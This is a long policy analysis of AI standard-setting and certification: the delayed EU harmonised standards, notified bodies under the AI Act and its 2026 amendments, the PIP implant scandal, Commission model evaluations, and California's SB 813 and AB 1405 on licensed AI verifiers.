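The Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own. Here a public authority with the power to deny a standard legal effect blocked a definition that suited companies. The dispute also delayed work on the standard by more than a year.

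Outsiders learned of the dispute mostly from anonymous interviews. The committee's agendas and minutes are not public, and its code of conduct forbids participants who use information from a meeting to reveal who else was there. The Commission defends this secrecy partly on commercial grounds, because CEN and CENELEC own the copyright in the drafts and their members sell the finished standards. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards that form part of EU law. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court did not rule on access to the documents used to prepare those standards.

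The European Ombudsman's office closed the case on 25 November 2026. The public file on the European Commission's reply lists the outcome as no maladministration, but the Ombudsman still called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The rules may change anyway, because the Commission has proposed a new law on European standards with requirements on transparency and inclusivity, as Adach (2026) describes in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*.

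### One standard finished, most of them late

CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. The Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, and the standards bodies later aimed for the end of that year. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, shows the progress of the main standards as of July.

| Subject | Standard | Status in July 2026 |
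|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Draft |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

The Commission cited EN 18286, the quality management standard, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, and the standard carried a presumption of compliance only from then. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that it "changes everything". The standard covers how a company organises its work: governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle. The standards on risk and bias, which come closer to the question of how much harm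 is acceptable, were still drafts in July.

The standards bodies attribute the delay to the technical difficulty, the need for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard before. Smith adds in *What happened* that the regulator asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of stalling to keep the work at ISO, but offered no direct evidence.

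The delay affected the law itself. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which postponed the duties for high-risk systems, gives late standards as one reason for amending the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) describes the Commission's original proposal, under which those duties would start once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or on fixed dates at the latest. Under such a rule, a standards committee can delay a law's duties until the fixed dates by not finishing its work.

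### A private standard with an insurer behind it

A private company can write a standard much faster because it doesn't need national delegations to agree. The best-known example is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, wrote it and combines it with audits and insurance for such agents.

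AIUC has since partnered with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls for areas such as security and privacy. Many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 adds quarterly technical tests of the agent, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate requires only a yearly audit.

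An insurer pays when a certified system fails, which gives it a reason to write a demanding standard. Rating agencies never had that reason. But the insurer pays only up to the limit of the policy. Suppose a policy covers $10 million and a certified agent causes $200 million of damage. The insurer loses $10 million, and the client or the victims bear the rest. The insurer's standard will probably be good at catching frequent, moderate losses, such as those from an agent that issues wrong refunds, and less good at catching rare disasters. An insurer that passes most of the risk to other insurers and keeps a commission has less reason to care about either kind of loss.

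Selling certification creates a different interest, in requirements that most clients can meet and that call for more paid tests. Quarterly retesting makes sense for safety, but it also brings in revenue. The AICPA has a similar interest because it writes the criteria for SOC 2 examinations, which its members sell. None of this shows that AIUC-1 is a poor standard. Buyers could judge it better if the author published its claims data, because they could then see whether certified agents fail less often than others.

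### Audits without settled criteria

AI companies agreed in the White House accord of 29 September 2026 to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would benefit from rules that favoured accredited firms, but earlier laws support her objection.

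New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. It requires employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The city finished the detailed rules in April 2023 and began enforcement that July. The rules require auditors to calculate an "impact ratio", the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide whether their tools meet that description.

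For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, as a job seeker might, for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not say how many of the others had broken the law, because an employer with no report might have no automated tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the law, or might be ignoring its duty. They called this "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have found a reason not to publish.

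The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years, and the city's helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

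The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU to pay for a yearly independent audit. The audit covers their compliance with the Act, including the duty to reduce risks to society by "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures. The European Commission published its detailed rules for these audits in February 2024, after the first audit period had begun. The rules set out the audit procedure in detail but do not define how much disinformation, for example, can remain if a measure is to count as effective.

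The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Ernst & Young audited Google's and Meta's services, the consultancy FTI Consulting audited X, and Holistic AI, a specialist start-up, audited Wikipedia. For each duty an auditor could conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and the reports contained all three. Without a common standard, a reader cannot tell whether a platform with fewer negative conclusions was safer or had a more lenient auditor. Before the reports appeared, Petros Terzis, Michael Veale and Noëlle Gaumann had warned in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) that traditional audit firms might reduce ambitious ideas for auditing algorithms to their own routines.

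### Setting the outcome or setting the method

New York prescribed a calculation without saying what result was acceptable. The EU did ask platforms for a result, but it gave auditors no way to measure it. Government could instead set a measurable outcome and let certifiers choose how to test for it. For Halden, the rule might let the assistant omit a recorded allergy in no more than 0.2% of summaries, the rate for nurses. Elected officials or a regulator would then be accountable for how many omissions patients must accept, and certifiers could improve their tests without waiting years for a committee.

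It would also address a common complaint about standards that prescribe procedures. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" for detecting bias and still harm people. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21 at the time, agreed that focusing on process makes outcomes harder to enforce.

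But whoever chooses the method can still change the result. Suppose the assistant missed three allergies in 1,800 short records and nine in the other 200, which came from patients with long histories. A certifier that tested only the short records would report an omission rate of 0.17%, and Halden would pass. The rate on the long records is 4.5%, more than twenty times the limit. A government that sets the required outcome must therefore also specify which patients the test has to represent, and it should repeat some of the tests itself on records that neither Halden nor the certifier has seen.

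Outcome standards work best for failures that are frequent enough to count. A certifier needs about 1,500 representative records without an omission to show with 95% confidence that the omission rate is below 0.2%. Showing at the same confidence level that a model gives dangerous help with a weapon less than once in a million requests would take about three million requests without a failure, and even that would be weak evidence of how the model responds to a determined attacker who searches for a request that works.

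For such dangers, a standard has to prescribe at least part of the method by setting the minimum time, access and budget that skilled testers get to try to break the safeguards. These minimums will become outdated quickly as models improve, so somebody must be able to raise them within months. A regulator can do that faster than JTC 21, but that speed would also let a government relax them for a favoured company.

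## Notified bodies under the EU AI Act

A notified body is an organisation, usually a private company, that an EU member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. The EU has relied on such bodies for decades to assess lifts, toys and medical devices, and the AI Act extends the arrangement to some AI systems. The Act requires a notified body's certificate for only a small share of the systems it classes as high-risk. Where it does, the provider (the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name) cannot lawfully sell the system without one.

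### From designation to certificate

Article 28 of the AI Act requires every member state to have a "notifying authority" that assesses would-be certifiers and monitors them afterwards, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The officials who decide on a certifier must be different people from those who assessed it, and the authority may not sell certification or advice itself.

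The applicant states which types of AI it can assess and attaches an accreditation certificate if it has one (Article 29). The authority then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the body is accredited and two months if it is not (Article 30). If anyone objects, the Commission decides. Providers can choose a body from any member state, so one lenient authority can affect what goes on sale in all 27 countries.

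ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers do not automatically qualify as notified bodies. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) report in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that Europe's association of accreditors prefers ISO/IEC 17065 for this work, which covers certifying products rather than management systems.

Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. But the provider normally chooses the body and pays its fee. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing or marketing high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that might conflict with their judgement. The body also needs enough expert staff of its own to judge any work it contracts out, and liability insurance unless the state assumes the liability.

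Under Annex VII, the notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, meaning its procedures for design, testing, data handling and monitoring after sale. It then examines the AI system's technical file, which covers its design, training data and test results. If the provider's tests don't satisfy the body, the body must run its own. If the training data don't meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. If the assessment is favourable, the body issues a certificate, and the provider signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

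Harmonised standards simplify this work. Once the Commission has cited a standard, a system that follows it is presumed to comply (Article 40), so the notified body can check whether the provider followed the standard without deciding what an "acceptable" risk is. Similarly, under Article 32, authorities presume that a body meeting the cited standards for certifiers satisfies Article 31, to the extent that the standards cover its requirements.

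Under Article 44, a certificate lasts up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for other high-risk systems. The notified body must reassess the system before renewing the certificate. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a set deadline. The provider can appeal. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment.

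The notifying authority must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation of a notified body that no longer meets the requirements (Article 36). If a member state fails to act, the Commission can do so itself (Article 37). Certificates that the body issued properly can stay valid for nine months, with extensions of up to a year, if the national authority sees no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for the systems. This protects customers who depend on those systems, but only if another body has time to take them on.

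### How few systems need a notified body

Annex III of the Act lists eight areas in which AI systems can count as high-risk. Biometrics is the only one in which the law ever requires a notified body. In the other seven, which include education, employment, credit, policing and migration, Article 43(2) prescribes "internal control", in which the provider checks its own system against the Act and declares that it complies. Software that ranks job applicants or marks exams can therefore go on sale without any outsider examining it. Under Article 6(3), a provider may also avoid the high-risk requirements by concluding that its listed system poses no significant risk, but it must document that conclusion and register the system.

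In the preamble to the 2024 Act, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment, at least at first, because certifiers came from product safety and had little experience of the different risks involved here. This was reasonable, since few product inspectors could say whether an exam-marking system treats pupils fairly. Article 43(6) lets the Commission extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas later, but it must consider whether the bodies have enough capacity. A shortage of certifiers would therefore be a legal reason for leaving providers to check their own systems.

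| Type of AI | Who checks it before sale | When the high-risk rules start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system that follows harmonised standards in full | Provider, or a notified body if the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system for which standards are missing or only partly followed | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in the other seven areas of Annex III | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
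| AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices | Usually the product's notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft | Whoever the law on that product names | Depends on that law |
| General-purpose models | Nobody has to certify them | Not applicable |

### A stadium camera and a dosing assistant

Suppose a company plans to start selling stadiums a camera system in January 2028 that finds banned fans by comparing faces in the crowd with stored photographs. The Act calls this remote biometric identification, and the company may sell the system only for uses that other laws permit. The company must go to a notified body unless the Commission cites JTC 21's unfinished standards on risk, data and the remaining requirements in time, or issues its own specifications.

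If the standards are ready and the company follows all of them, it is no longer required to get an outside assessment and may check the system itself, although the system is just as capable of misidentifying people as before. The company might still choose a notified body to reassure its customers. If it sells to the police or to immigration authorities and needs an outside assessment, the market surveillance authority, a public regulator, carries it out instead of a notified body.

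Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws already require an outside assessment of the product. Halden's assistant, which only summarises patient records, might fall outside both this rule and Annex III. If Halden adds a feature that recommends drug doses, the software becomes a medical device that informs treatment, and EU device law generally requires a notified body to assess such devices. From August 2028, the same body must also check that the software meets the AI Act's requirements, such as whether the training data represent the patients who will receive the doses and whether a doctor can override a recommendation.

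Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names, object to making the AI Act depend on product law in this way. Adding AI can make a harmless product dangerous, but Article 6(1) does not classify the AI as high-risk unless the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. Most custom-made medical devices need no such assessment, even when a wrong result could kill the patient. Software made to order for one person's treatment could therefore avoid both a notified body and the high-risk rules.

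They also found that several product procedures involve no audit of the manufacturer's quality system. In some, the notified body examines a specimen of the product, which makes more sense for a lift component that the factory will copy exactly than for software that the provider will keep updating. The legislators' 2026 amendments, adopted after *Technology and Regulation* had accepted the article, deal with much of this second objection by requiring an assessment of the quality system for AI in these products and continued surveillance afterwards.

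### What the 2026 amendments changed

The amending regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026/1744) took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start of the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for assessment.

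The new dates also determine which systems escape assessment. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without a certificate as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The stadium company could therefore avoid a notified body by launching in November 2027. A significant redesign would end the exemption, even if it made the system safer, so the company would have a reason to leave the old design alone.

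Notified bodies that already work under the product laws can assess AI in those products before they are designated under the AI Act, provided that their existing notification covered the Act's main tests of independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028. According to the preamble, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for product AI begin in August 2028. The operative article sets only the application deadline. If the preamble's limit applies, a body whose application was still pending in August 2028 could not issue the certificates its clients would by then need.

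To speed up designation, a body can submit a single application under the AI Act and a product law if the product law provides for one. A new Annex XIV lists codes for the kinds of AI a body may assess. One group of codes covers the product or biometric use, and another covers the technology, with separate entries for image processing, text, generative AI and emerging types such as agents. If Halden's dosing assistant runs on a large language model, Halden will eventually need a body that has the code for generative AI as well as an ordinary medical-device designation. The codes should keep bodies from assessing technology they aren't qualified to assess, but they will also leave Halden with fewer bodies to choose from.

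The amendments also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. It now has exclusive authority over most AI systems that a company builds on its own or its corporate group's general-purpose model, and over AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Some fields remain with national authorities, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice.

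If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the provider applies to the Commission. The Commission must assign the work to a notified body, which acts on its behalf. It can withdraw the work immediately if the body performs badly. The provider pays the body directly. Since product AI stays with national authorities and providers check most Annex III systems themselves, this procedure will apply mainly to biometrics. A developer that used its own model to build a tool that recognises emotions from faces would have to follow this procedure. Halden's dosing assistant would not fall under it even if Halden had trained the underlying model.

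### How many authorities and bodies exist

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. By 17 June 2026, only nine of the 27 had designated both, according to a table maintained by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Another twelve, including Germany and France, had appointed one of the two, announced their plans or proposed legislation. The remaining six had designated neither.

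In April 2026 the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* listed a national contact point for only eight countries, and three of those appointments still awaited final adoption. The Future of Life Institute's count of nine may be too high. It includes Denmark because of a law in force since August 2025, but the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor.

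The certifiers are further behind than the authorities. Team-NB, the association of medical-device notified bodies, said in a statement on the amendments that designation under the AI Act could start only after further EU and national measures, perhaps in early 2027. It warned that this would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and assess their clients' products, and it expected bottlenecks towards the deadline. Its members would benefit from simpler designation and more time, so they have an interest in stressing the difficulty. But their last experience of new EU rules, which followed one of the worst failures in the history of notified bodies, supports the warning.

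### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that Jean-Claude Mas founded in 1991, sold silicone breast implants around the world. As a medical device manufacturer, it needed a notified body, and in 1997 it chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland. PIP stated in its file that the implants contained a medical-grade gel from an American supplier, NuSil. But for years it filled most of them with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. Before audits, employees hid the industrial ingredients and the paperwork for them.

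French surgeons began reporting that an unusual number of the implants had ruptured. In March 2010 government inspectors visited the factory and found the unapproved gel. The authorities took the implants off the market, and PIP went into liquidation. Estimates of how many women had received PIP implants range from 300,000 to 400,000. In December 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud. The company had no money left, so many of the women sued the certifier.

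TÜV Rheinland had assessed PIP's quality system and its design file. Its auditors visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008, and PIP knew about every visit in advance. They never examined the finished implants or PIP's business records. The purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because PIP was buying far too little NuSil gel for the number of implants it sold. But the auditors were checking whether PIP's procedures and documents met the rules, which they did on paper.

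Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what the device law had required of the certifier. On 16 February 2017 the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records. But a body with evidence that a device might not comply had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the certifier's role was to protect patients, but that national law determined whether a negligent certifier owed them compensation. In June 2017 the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim.

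French courts disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In November 2013 the commercial court in Toulon held the firm liable to more than 1,600 women and awarded each of them a provisional €3,000. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed that judgment in 2015, finding that the firm had met its obligations. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered the firm to pay €60 million to 20,000 other women. France's highest civil court overturned the Aix decision in October 2018 and sent the case to the Paris appeal court. In May 2021, eleven years after the inspectors' visit, that court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

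TÜV Rheinland said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it. A certifier that announces its visits and relies on the client's file will usually miss deliberate fraud, even if its auditors are competent. Deception would be even easier with AI, because a provider could show assessors one version of a model and run another for its customers. To guard against this, an assessor could use the system as an ordinary customer, without telling the provider, and compare the answers with those of the version it had assessed.

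After the scandal, the Commission urged notified bodies to make surprise visits. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires at least one unannounced audit every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits and access to the provider's premises but sets no minimum number of unannounced visits. Halden would therefore face a surprise audit of its dosing assistant under medical-device law, but the stadium company might never face one.

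### Fewer bodies and longer queues

The 2017 regulation also made it much harder to become a notified body for medical devices. Existing bodies had to reapply and undergo a joint assessment by national and EU experts. About 80 bodies certified devices at the start of the 2010s, and stricter checks after the PIP scandal had already cut that number to fewer than 60 by 2017. Only 20 bodies held the new designation when the regulation took full effect in May 2021, and about 50 held it by the end of 2024.

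Manufacturers had to replace almost 23,000 certificates issued under the old rules, more than 17,000 of which were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. By October 2022 manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications, and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Even if the bodies had issued all of those since May 2021, their rate was about 1,400 a year, and replacing the old certificates would have taken some sixteen years. New bodies and growing experience would have shortened that, but not enough to meet the deadline.

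When certifiers compete for clients, a manufacturer can threaten to leave a strict one, but during a shortage, with queues of more than a year, it has nowhere else to go. The certifier can then decide whom to accept, whom to serve first and how much to charge. A large manufacturer with hundreds of products is a more attractive client than a start-up with one, and small companies complained that they could not find a body to take them. Even without corruption, certifiers that filled their limited time with their most profitable work could leave competitors of the established manufacturers waiting years to enter the market.

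Regulators lose some of their power too. If a regulator withdrew the designation of a body responsible for thousands of certificates, hospitals would run short of devices, or all the body's clients would have to turn to other bodies that are already full. In March 2023 the EU avoided the expected shortages by extending many old certificates until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. As a result, some devices could still be on sale under the old rules as late as 18 years after the PIP fraud came to light.

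Stricter admission was still justified, since many weak certifiers would have been worse than a queue. The EU's mistake was to set a deadline for every manufacturer to get a new certificate before there were enough bodies to issue them. It could repeat that mistake under the AI Act in August 2028, when the medical-device bodies will have to take on AI assessments while they are finishing the last of the extended certificates. The Act's new start dates apply however many bodies are ready. If too few are ready, legislators will have to choose between keeping useful medical AI off the market and postponing the rules again.

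### The Commission's own evaluations

Notified bodies do not check general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer can put a new model on the EU market without a certificate, but must meet the Act's duties to document the model and, if it is among the most capable, to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission alone enforces these duties. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

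Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or by other means, including the source code, and may appoint independent experts. Depending on the findings, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Unlike a notified body, the Commission can act without an application from the developer and does not have to reach a verdict before release. A favourable evaluation does not give the developer a certificate to show customers.

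A scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers, advises the AI Office. The panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission decides whether an alert leads to an evaluation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

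Developers of general-purpose models have no harmonised standards to follow either. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not yet requested any. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice instead, but doing so does not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission thus has more discretion over these models than a notified body has over a medical device, but fewer people to exercise it. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. If a thorough evaluation occupied six of them for three months, the unit could complete 24 a year, with no staff left for other work. By November the Commission was already questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

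## American plans to license private verifiers

The European Commission has a few dozen officials to examine the most capable AI models. Several American plans would give that work to private firms and let the government decide which firms may do it. Americans usually call these firms independent verification organizations, or IVOs. California passed a law on IVOs in September 2026, and bills in Congress would require the largest developers to hire one.

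### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law scholar, and Jack Clark, who now works at Anthropic, first set out the idea behind these plans in December 2019, before ChatGPT was released. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives the fullest version. Hadfield and Clark argue that existing regulation has two weaknesses. Legislatures and agencies cannot turn their goals into technical rules as fast as AI changes, and public employees have little incentive to invent new ways of testing it. Industry committees have the technical knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide how much discrimination or danger the public should accept.

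In a regulatory market, the government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve that outcome. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of them, but it can choose which one and switch later. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on strictness, because all must achieve the same outcome to keep their licences.

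If the health ministry imposed the 0.2% limit on omitted allergies, one licensed regulator might test a sample of Halden's summaries every month. Another might install software that compares each summary with the full record and catches omissions before a doctor sees the summary. Halden could hire either. It would pay for the testing, and the regulators would have a commercial reason to find better and cheaper methods. If the ministry's own checks showed that one regulator's clients omitted allergies in 0.5% of summaries, that regulator could lose its licence.

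The scheme works only if the government can state and measure the outcome, the field has enough companies to support several regulators, and officials are willing to revoke licences. Hadfield and Clark do not assume that these conditions will be met. They blame the failures of the credit rating agencies and of the Boeing 737 MAX partly on governments that neglected to supervise the private parties they relied on.

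### Could the state do the work itself?

The main objection, from Weil (2026) in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, is that developers would choose and pay their verifiers, which tempts verifiers to be lenient. Supporters answer that the government would revoke the licences of lenient verifiers. Weil argues that this would take government experts who can second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies, and that a government with such experts would have much less reason to delegate the work. He would rather make developers buy liability insurance, so that the insurer that judges the risk also pays for its mistakes.

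Hadfield and Clark agree that the government would still need its own technical staff, but they think it would need fewer. In a field with 1,000 companies, officials could supervise perhaps five or ten private regulators. Those regulators would give officials several sources of information about the industry and would have a reason to expose rivals that cheat. The companies' fees would also cover part of the cost of regulation.

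This reply is convincing where there are many companies and the results are easy to count. A few nurses could check a sample of Halden's summaries without knowing how to audit a language model. But frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers, so the government would have nearly as many verifiers to supervise as companies. Hadfield and Clark themselves doubt that competition among regulators can survive in a field of two or three companies. Officials also cannot use a count of catastrophes to measure how well a verifier prevents them.

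In Hadfield and Clark's own example of frontier regulation, the government would try to stop models from helping terrorists make biological weapons by requiring each developer to hire a licensed red-teaming firm. The firm's staff would attack a model's safeguards to find weaknesses. A group of experts would license only firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model can withstand the best attacks known. The experts would have to decide what counts as high confidence and which attacks are the best, and keep revising both answers, and people who can do that could probably test a model themselves.

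But they could not test many models. Suppose a thorough test takes twenty specialists three months, and four specialists can check the finished work in two weeks. A government team of four could check about 25 tests a year, but would need fifteen months to carry out one. Licensing can therefore help a government with few specialists oversee more tests, but it still needs some specialists of its own.

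### How SB 813 lost its liability protection and its commission

Under the original 2025 version of California's SB 813, as Weil describes it, the state attorney general would accredit private organisations to set safety standards, and developers that met those standards would gain protection from lawsuits over harm their AI caused. The fiscal note in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) calls this protection a "rebuttable presumption", so an injured person could still try to overturn it with evidence. Even a mistaken certificate would have saved a developer money, much as a mistaken AAA rating did for a bank that held mortgage securities. Weil adds that such protection encourages developers to do whatever earns it and to neglect other precautions that might prevent more harm.

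The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes the IVO model, sponsored the bill, and Senator Jerry McNerney wrote it. By January 2026 McNerney had proposed a state commission to designate the IVOs. The Senate's analysts recorded support from Fathom and 21 individuals. The opponents included business groups such as the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, but also the Consumer Attorneys of California, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Some opponents may still have been objecting to the liability protection, which the fiscal note continued to describe.

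In the June version, the commission would also write standards. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes two levels. A "minimum compliance standard" would define what a system must do to comply with state law, and an "advanced safety standard" would recognise systems that did substantially better. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standard. The governor would appoint five of the seven commissioners. Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that this would give one branch of government too much influence, and McNerney agreed to let the two houses of the legislature appoint one member each.

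By July the bill had gained more supporters, including the Omidyar Network, Oakland Privacy and the Little Hoover Commission. The consumer attorneys, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the children's group no longer appeared among its registered opponents, probably in large part because the bill no longer included the liability protection. The remaining opposition came from business. The Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven people could know enough to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and everything else that uses AI. TechNet expected states to adopt conflicting definitions of best practice.

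Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and its duty to write standards. The Business Software Alliance's letter to McNerney dated 25 August, *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), welcomed the changes but still opposed the bill. The alliance thought it premature to designate verifiers before deciding which AI systems needed verification, and it wanted California to rely on international accreditation. OpenAI, an alliance member, supported the final bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Senate approved the last amendments 37 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

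### What California enacted

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a bill-tracking page, reproduces the bill's final text. The bill gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how AI auditors can qualify as IVOs. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable measurements and methods, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. Halden therefore cannot promise its verifier a bonus for a favourable report, but it can still hire a different verifier next year.

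The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. These have to take account of:

- failures to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

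The list does not include harm caused by systems that the IVO judged safe. The agency could treat such harm as evidence of incompetence, but it would have to make that case itself.

The larger gap is that nothing in the law requires the agency to say how safe an AI system has to be. Each applicant proposes the benchmarks and methods it wants to use, and the agency must study existing standards and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies. In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government sets the required outcome and private regulators find ways to achieve it. When the commission was removed from SB 813, California kept the licensing part of that scheme but lost the part that was supposed to make it democratic.

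The law compensates by giving an IVO's work little legal force. Developers do not have to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to build or sell AI in California. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable. The agency must also state on its website that publishing its criteria is not a state endorsement of any AI system.

In a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed a standard "identified" under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This clause does not require a designated IVO to have performed the audit, so designation will be valuable mainly as a sign of competence.

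The Business Software Alliance objected that the law does not explain who identifies a standard, how they do so, or how a court should decide whether the standard fits the system in question. It also feared that companies would feel forced to buy audits to protect themselves from lawsuits. It asked legislators to state that a company's decision not to have an audit could not by itself establish negligence, but the enacted law contains no such sentence. If most of Halden's competitors buy audits and Halden does not, the lawyers of a patient who sues will ask why. Voluntary audits could therefore become necessary in practice, although courts would decide case by case how much the lack of an audit mattered.

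### A registry that becomes compulsory in 2029

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it, and McNerney worked with her to make the two laws fit together. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a public registry of AI auditors, which the Government Operations Agency must open by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering.

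A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. This would include checking whether a developer follows the safety procedures that California law requires. It might not include the work of a laboratory that only measures whether a model can write malicious software, so some of the evaluators who know most about frontier models may not have to register for their usual work.

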